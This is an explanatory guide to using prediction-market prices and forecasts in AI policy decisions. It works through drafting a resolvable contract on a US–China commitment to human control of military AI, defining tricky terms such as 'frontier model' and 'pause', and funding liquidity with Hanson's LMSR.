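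An AI system's trading profits are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) also show, in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, that a system can make money while being less accurate than the market. If an event has a 60% chance, the price is 50 cents and a system estimates 90%, the system profits on average by buying Yes, even though the market's estimate is closer.

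AI forecasters have an advantage over market prices because they give reasons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes explanations from three AI systems next to forecasts from political scientists and Metaculus. A team can check whether an explanation refers to the right bill and deadline, but it can't tell from a price what traders were thinking. The political scientists' forecasts also need care because they are usually pessimistic, and the site provides a version corrected for this.

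### Whether policymakers should use prices more

Supporters of wider use can point out that a price is public, changes within minutes of news, and leaves a record that anyone can check later. Most pundits and consultants offer none of this. In the laboratory experiment by Choo and colleagues, people who distrusted the prices because of possible manipulation earned less than they would have by following the prices. A team that refuses to use a price still has to make some assumption about whether a law will pass.

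Critics reply that markets handle the most important questions worst. *Mantic Monday*, a column by Alexander, lists some of these questions, such as whether selling US chips to China will help China win the AI race. These questions take too long to resolve, depend on a condition, or are hard to judge, and traders can make money faster on sport. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that markets on the arrival of human-level AI tend to use narrow, easily reached definitions, which probably makes their forecast dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

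The critics are mostly right about using prices in public argument. A headline can include "17%" but not the list of laws that would count, and readers can't fill in what's missing. The objections are weaker inside an organisation, where staff can read the resolution rule, allow a wider range of probabilities than the price implies, and notice that a panel of forecasters disagrees. To choose between policies, staff need other evidence anyway, such as what happened in states that passed similar laws.

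### A short decision procedure

1. Write down the decision, the options, and the probability at which you would switch from one to another. If no plausible price would change your choice, ignore the market.
2. Check that the rule covers the event your decision depends on. If it doesn't, look for another contract or ask a panel.
3. Turn the price into a range, allowing for thin trading, known biases and resolution risk.
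4. If the whole range is on one side of your switching point, act on it.
5. If it isn't, estimate what better information would be worth in staff-days. Consider waiting for the next vote, then a panel or an AI forecaster that hasn't seen the price.
6. For a choice between policies, ask what else could make both the policy and the outcome more likely. Unless something like a coin toss decides the policy, treat a conditional price as a hint.
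7. Ask whether your own actions, or publishing the number, would change the outcome. If so, estimate the chance separately for each thing you might do.
8. Record the price, the date, your estimate and what you decided, so that you can check later whether using the market helped.

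## Writing a contract on AI policy that can be forecast and resolved

Often, no listed contract covers the event a governance team's decision depends on. The team can then write its own question and give it to a panel of forecasters, open it as a play-money market, or propose it to an exchange. In each case, the resolution rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply and still cover what the team wants to know.

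### An agreement with no text

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is much narrower and says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

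Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that phrase doesn't single out military use. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

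Traders on both sides of the question "Will the US and China reach an AI agreement by December 31, 2026?" would have a fair case. Holders of Yes could point to a cabinet member describing an agreement on television, and holders of No could reply that there is no text and that China hasn't confirmed the military part. The question might also have resolved two months earlier, because Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi's September visit to Washington.

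No real contract seems to have covered the November agreement. The closest was a Polymarket contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a "U.S.-China AI safety channel" by May 22, 2026. When Struct recorded it, a few hours into trading, seven people had traded $72 worth of shares. Its rule excluded negotiations and expressions of openness, but an announcement counted even if the channel was not yet working. The September announcement would have qualified, but it came four months after the deadline. The November agreement would not have qualified, because a promise about military decisions is neither a channel nor a dialogue.

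That contract required only an American announcement, whatever China said. A 2025 Polymarket contract on a US–China trade deal was stricter. According to Struct, it counted only deals that both governments had officially announced, and by that standard a contract on the November agreement would probably have resolved No. A third approach is to name several sources without ranking them. ClearMarket's *Will the US and China reach a tariff agreement by December 31?* labels the rule of one such contract "multiple sources, no tie-break". The lack of a tie-break is a serious weakness when Washington and Beijing describe the same meeting differently.

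### The decision comes first

Suppose a research group is deciding whether to hire someone in 2027 to work out how each country could check the other's promises about military AI. The job is worth funding if the two governments put a promise in writing, because officials will then need to define terms like "human involvement", which a spoken understanding would not require. So the group needs a question about whether both governments will make a written commitment. A group that only wanted to know whether relations were improving might care more about a spoken understanding and would need a different question.

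The next step is to choose an act that the public can observe, such as two governments publishing a text, because outsiders can't check whether their leaders agreed in private. The drawback is that the contract will resolve No if the leaders sincerely agree but keep it secret, and Yes if their governments publish a promise that nobody intends to keep.

That makes the second draft "Will the US and China publicly commit to human control of military AI by June 30, 2027?" This is better, but Bessent's interview was also public, so it might still count. The draft also leaves open whether a narrower promise would be enough. For example, after Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House account, archived by the American Presidency Project, recorded that they had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

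### Filling in the rule

The group still has eight choices to make, and each one gives something up.

| Choice | In this contract | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Both national governments | One side's claim can't settle the question | Misses an agreement that one side keeps quiet about |
| Legal instrument | Any official text, binding or not | Covers the statements that summits usually produce | Treats an account of a meeting like a treaty |
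| Threshold | Human involvement in at least major military operations | Covers both versions of the promise Bessent described | A weak promise counts |
| Source | Named government offices, then news agencies | The judges know where to look | Misses texts from other offices |
| Date | Publication by the deadline | Event and evidence arrive together | Misses a text signed in June and published in July |
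| Edge cases | A few likely ones, decided in advance | Fewer arguments later | A longer rule, which is harder to read |
| Fallback | No, if the judges can't find both texts | The question always ends | Treats missing evidence as a No |
| Judge | Named people who don't trade on it | No conflict of interest | Somebody has to recruit them |

The finished rule might read as follows.

**Will the US and China both publish a commitment to human involvement in military AI decisions by June 30, 2027?**

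1. This question resolves Yes if both governments publish a written commitment that a human will be involved when AI is used in decisions to launch military operations. Otherwise it resolves No.
2. Both texts must appear between December 10, 2026 and 11:59 p.m. Washington time on June 30, 2027.
3. The governments may publish one joint text or two separate ones. If they publish two, each must present the commitment as shared with the other country. Treaties, memorandums, joint statements and official accounts of meetings all count.
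4. The US text must come from the White House, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Chinese text must come from the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the State Council or Xinhua, the state news agency. Interviews, speeches, social media posts and transcripts of spoken remarks don't count.
5. "AI" includes "super intelligence" and autonomous weapons. "Involved" includes human control, approval, judgement and oversight.
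6. A commitment that covers only major military operations counts. One that covers only nuclear weapons doesn't, and neither does a general statement about AI that leaves out military use.
7. A statement by a larger group of countries counts if both governments sign it. Voting for or sponsoring a United Nations resolution doesn't count. If a government later withdraws from its commitment, a Yes stands.
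8. The judges use the governments' own websites first. If a page is unavailable, they use the full text as published by Reuters, and failing that by the Associated Press.
9. Three named judges, who may not trade on this question, rule by majority by July 14, 2027. If they can't establish that both texts appeared in time, the answer is No.

Without Clause 5, a trader could argue that an American text about "super intelligence" ("SI") wasn't about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua's list calls the new dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

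The UN exclusion in clause 7 is also practical, because by late 2024 each country had already co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, and the group would learn little from a similar gesture. It takes little effort to name a known event that almost qualifies, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in its question on AI regulation.

Having a contract resolve on publication removes most of the gap between when something happens and when people can prove it. Other contracts can't avoid this gap, and a good model for them is Kalshi's *CASEWIN*, a template for contracts on who wins a lawsuit. Trading stops the night before the chosen date, the court has to rule before that date, and the contract can stay open for another week while evidence arrives. The template also ranks its sources, from the court's own records down to news outlets. The choice of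 time zone still matters, because 11:59 p.m. on June 30 in Washington is 11:59 a.m. on July 1 in Beijing, so a Chinese text dated July 1 could meet a June 30 deadline set in Washington time.

If the contract resolves No by default, its price gives the chance that the judges will find both texts. That is closer to what the research group needs to know than the price under a refund clause like Kalshi's.

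### A clear rule can cover the wrong event

Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* has one of the most carefully specified resolution rules among markets on US–China AI policy. The rule, which an automated system wrote from research papers, requires the two governments to commit to a single, specific set of safety tests or evaluation methods. They must do so in a joint document or in matching statements issued within 24 hours of each other, and cabinet-level officials or their deputies must endorse the commitment.

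The contract's page showed a 25% chance, although nobody had traded on it. That figure wasn't the author's forecast either, because the explanation below gave a chance of about 7%.

The rule is also too narrow for most readers. If the two countries agreed to accept each other's safety tests, many people would call that a breakthrough, but the rule excludes it unless both adopt identical methods. Read literally, the endorsement clause might also exclude a document signed only by Trump and Xi, because neither president is a cabinet-level official or a deputy.

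Every added condition makes this worse. Suppose a real breakthrough would have a 70% chance of meeting each of four conditions, independently of the others, and so a 24% chance of meeting all four (0.7⁴). If only a breakthrough could produce a Yes, a price of 3 cents would then imply a 12.5% chance of a breakthrough (0.03 / 0.24). A reader who took the price as the chance of a breakthrough would underestimate it by a factor of four, even if the judges never disagreed about the rule.

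Kalshi's lawsuit template has the same weakness because it considers money first when deciding who won. Suppose a campaign group sued an AI company to stop it releasing a model, and the court awarded the group $1,000 but allowed the release. The group would count as the winner, provided the company received nothing. The contract would be easy to resolve, but it would give the wrong answer to anyone who wanted to know whether the court would block the release.

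The team can test a rule by imagining three or four forms the event it cares about could take and checking how many the rule covers. A condition that excludes some of them is worth keeping only if it prevents a likely argument. Shorter rules are also easier to read, and rules that are harder to read have led to more disputes on Polymarket.

### Four terms that cause trouble

| Term | What people may disagree about | What the rule should fix |
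|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Whether it means the newest, the largest or the most capable, and whether unreleased models count | A compute threshold, a list of companies, or a definition from a named law |
| AI safety | Whether it covers catastrophes, child protection, bias or military use | A list of the duties or topics that count |
| Pause | Whether companies must stop training or only releasing, and whether they must announce it | The activity, the companies and the minimum length |
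| Best model | Which test, which version, and on what day | The leaderboard, its settings, the time of reading and a tie-break |

The phrase "AI safety" can make a contract's rule too broad or too narrow. The rule for Polymarket's safety channel contract included "AI governance, or equivalent issues", so a dialogue about AI standards for trade might have counted. Polymarket's contract on an "AI safety bill" could resolve No even if a law passed that required developers to publish safety plans. In both cases, a title that named the act instead of using the phrase would be safer.

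A "pause" is hard to observe. If three companies release nothing for 60 days, they may have paused, or they may be between releases. They could also stop releasing models but keep training them, which outsiders can't see. A resolvable version would be "Will at least two of these five companies publish a commitment to stop training models above a stated size for at least 30 days?" This version would miss any pause that companies don't announce, and it would count a commitment that they break a week later.

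Kalshi had a contract on the "top AI model" whose rule didn't name a ranking. Two companies can each lead a respected ranking on the same day, one for coding and one for general conversation. The exchange's staff would then have to choose a ranking after seeing who led each, and traders would be betting on that choice. A similar Polymarket contract, on whether Anthropic would have "the best AI model" at the end of May 2026, had $545,000 in volume on Struct.

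A contract that resolves by a leaderboard has to do more than name it. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in the LMArena ranking that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released to the public. The contract should therefore state whether a model has to be publicly available, and what happens if the site changes its scoring method or closes. With such a contract, traders forecast one website's ranking, which may have little to do with which model is most capable or most dangerous.

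### Compute thresholds and named laws

A compute threshold defines a "frontier model" by the number of calculations used to train it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

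Developers often don't publish the figure, so the rule also has to specify whose estimate counts, such as the research group Epoch AI's, and how the contract resolves if that estimate is a range that spans the threshold.

Compute thresholds become outdated. Suppose developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would then take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, if training budgets keep growing, many models above the thresholds will be ordinary products. This probably won't matter for a contract that ends within a year. For a five-year contract, a better choice would be a group that changes with the field, such as the five developers with the largest training runs, although the judge would then have to work out who they are.

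A contract that refers to a specific law is easier to draft, because legislators have already argued over the definitions. But a law or executive order can be revoked before the contract resolves. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A contract on how many companies would report under the order during 2025 would have depended on a requirement that ended within three weeks of the new year.

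When a contract takes a definition from a law, the drafter has to decide in advance whether later amendments will apply. The wording "as defined in SB 53 on January 1, 2027" gives forecasters a fixed target, but the definition may be out of date by the time the contract resolves. Using "as defined in SB 53 at the time" keeps the definition current, but forecasters then have to predict amendments too. A fixed definition seems better for a question about what companies will do, because otherwise a legislature could change the answer even if no company changed its behavior. For a question about what regulators will require, the definition should change with the law.

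### Several narrow questions and a deadline series

No single observable act captures a goal like "the US and China cooperate to keep military AI under human control". The research group could cover more of it with a few narrow questions:

- Will both governments publish a commitment? (the rule above)
- Will the AI dialogue, under either of its names, hold at least two official meetings by June 30, 2027?
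- Will both governments confirm that the incident channel is operating?
- Will either government publish a definition of human control for military AI?

The four questions can resolve differently, and the pattern can be informative. Regular meetings with no published commitment would suggest that the talks had stalled or were dealing with something else. A definition without a joint commitment might still justify hiring someone. The group should write down beforehand which combinations would change its decision, because afterwards it is easy to pick the question that gave the welcome answer. The questions are also closely related, so four Yes answers are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. If relations between the two countries collapse, all four will probably resolve No.

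For the main question, a series of contracts with successive deadlines shows when to expect a commitment. The first deadline could be December 31, 2026, because Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The next two could be March 31 and June 30, 2027. Every contract should have the same rule apart from the date. Otherwise, the differences between their prices won't show how likely a commitment is between one deadline and the next.

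Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is a much longer series. Forecasters gave a 19% chance that the US and China would be party to such a treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, which implies an 11% chance that this first happens between 2030 and 2035. "Party to" in the title needs a definition, because a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is usually not yet a party.

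A question that lists possible answers also needs an "other" option. Rahman and colleagues note that Polymarket's contract on the HBO documentary about the inventor of Bitcoin listed 15 names, but the film named somebody else. A question on which document will contain the first US–China commitment could fail the same way if it offered only "treaty", "joint statement" and "memorandum".

More questions also mean fewer people forecasting each one. A panel can answer ten questions in an afternoon, but ten contracts with seven traders each won't produce ten useful prices, so it is probably better to list one or two on an exchange.

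### Paying for liquidity

Few people will research an obscure AI policy question for the chance to win $20 from another trader. A sponsor can fix this by funding an automated market maker that is always available to trade and loses money on average to better-informed traders. The standard design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

Let y and n be the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and let b be a number the sponsor chooses. The market maker keeps track of

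C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of Yes at any moment is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

With no shares sold, the price is 50 cents and C is b × ln 2. Buying Yes raises the price, and the larger b is, the more shares it takes to raise it by a given amount.

Suppose the contract resolves Yes. The sponsor owes y dollars and has collected C − b × ln 2. The formula for the price can be rewritten as y = C + b × ln p, so the sponsor's loss is

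loss = y − C + b × ln 2 = b × ln 2 + b × ln p

Since p can't go above 1, ln p is never positive, and the loss can't exceed b × ln 2. The same holds for No. Here is what happens with b = $1,000 if traders only buy Yes:

| Final price of Yes | Shares sold | Traders pay | Sponsor's result if Yes | Sponsor's result if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 405 | $223 | −$182 | +$223 |
| 80 cents | 1,386 | $916 | −$470 | +$916 |
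| 95 cents | 2,944 | $2,303 | −$642 | +$2,303 |
| 99.9 cents | 6,907 | $6,215 | −$692 | +$6,215 |

The sponsor can lose at most $693 and can pay that amount into a fund before trading starts. If traders move the price to 80 cents and 80% is the right probability, the sponsor loses an average of 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916, or about $193, which is the price of the information.

To choose b, the research group can start from how much a better estimate is worth. If it is worth six staff-days at $400 each, the group shouldn't risk more than $2,400, which allows a b of about $3,460. A larger b also makes the price more expensive to manipulate. Moving it from 50 to 55 cents costs $105 when b is $1,000 and about $365 when b is $3,460. Neither cost would stop a determined lobbying group, so the sponsor still has to watch for unexplained price jumps.

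The b × ln 2 limit applies only if the price starts at 50 cents, which is a bad starting price for an unlikely event. If everybody already thinks the chance is 10%, the first trader can push the price down from 50 to 10 cents and make $588 when the answer turns out to be No, without telling the sponsor anything new. Starting at 10 cents avoids this loss but raises the maximum loss to b × ln(1/0.1), or $2,303, because the sponsor sells Yes shares cheaply and has to pay out on them if the answer is Yes. The sponsor has to choose between a small loss that is very likely and a larger one that is unlikely.

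Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, because these scale better and fit regulation more easily, as Gu and colleagues note. A sponsor there would have to pay a trading firm to keep buy and sell orders open, and would have no formula for its maximum loss. Rahman and colleagues note that whoever creates a Polymarket contract neither sets the opening price nor risks any money, so a new contract can easily start with an empty order book. A small group could more realistically run an LMSR on a play-money site with a prize, or pay a panel. Either option also avoids offering a large cash reward to officials who could time an announcement to win it.

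### Testing the draft

A good way to test each draft before opening a question is to apply it to past events as if they had fallen within its dates. AI policy offers many suitable events. After a November 2023 summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called an agreement to hold AI talks a "modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. The last three rows are invented.

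| Event | "Reach an AI agreement" | "Publicly commit to human control of military AI" | Finished rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: agreement to hold AI talks | Unclear | No | No |
| November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| September 2026: AI dialogue and incident channel | Probably yes | No | No |
| November 2026: Bessent describes a spoken agreement | Unclear | Unclear | No |
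| Both governments publish a promise on "major operations" | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Washington publishes the promise, and Beijing's text only keeps AI "under human control" | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Both sign a 40-country declaration on autonomous weapons that requires human approval | Unclear | Probably yes | Yes |

The finished rule gives a definite answer every time, and all four real events come out as No. Those answers seem right, rather than a sign that the rule is too strict, because none of the four events would have given the new employee a shared text on military operations to work on. Forecasters should also see this record, since it suggests that summits between the two countries rarely produce such a text.

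The drafter is poorly placed to judge whether a rule is clear, so the next test uses five readers who had no part in writing it. Each gets the rule and the list of events, without the answers, and decides every event independently. If one reader in five would misread a clause, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten readers it is 89%. When readers disagree, it is better to fix the wording than to explain it to them, because future traders won't hear the explanation. It also helps to have one reader argue for Yes on every event and another for No, as people with money on the outcome would. A language model can be an extra reader, but several models may miss the same problem.

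### Clarifying a rule after forecasting starts

The contract will still have some gaps. Suppose that in February 2027 a forecaster asks whether "appropriate human supervision" would satisfy clause 5. The judges can fill that gap by answering then, before any such text exists. If they wait until both governments have published those words, they will be choosing which traders win, much as Polymarket did with its note on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

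The research group should therefore publish its policy on clarifications along with the rule:

- Anyone can ask a question, and the judges answer in public within a week.
- An answer can explain how existing words apply to a new case. It can't add a condition or move the deadline.
- The original text stays on the page, and each note has a date.
- Once a text has appeared that might count, the judges issue no more notes. They rule on it and give their reasons.

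The last of these may make traders wait weeks to learn how the judges read an ambiguous word, but it stops anyone from lobbying for a note when they already know which one would pay them.

A clarification can change a contract's price even if nobody's expectations about the policy have changed. If forecasters give the question a 12% chance of resolving yes, and 4 points of that come from texts that promise only "supervision", a note excluding such texts should lower the forecast to 8%. A forecasting panel should ask all its members to update after each note. In a market, traders who see the note first can profit from those who haven't read it, so the judges should announce in advance when they will post it.
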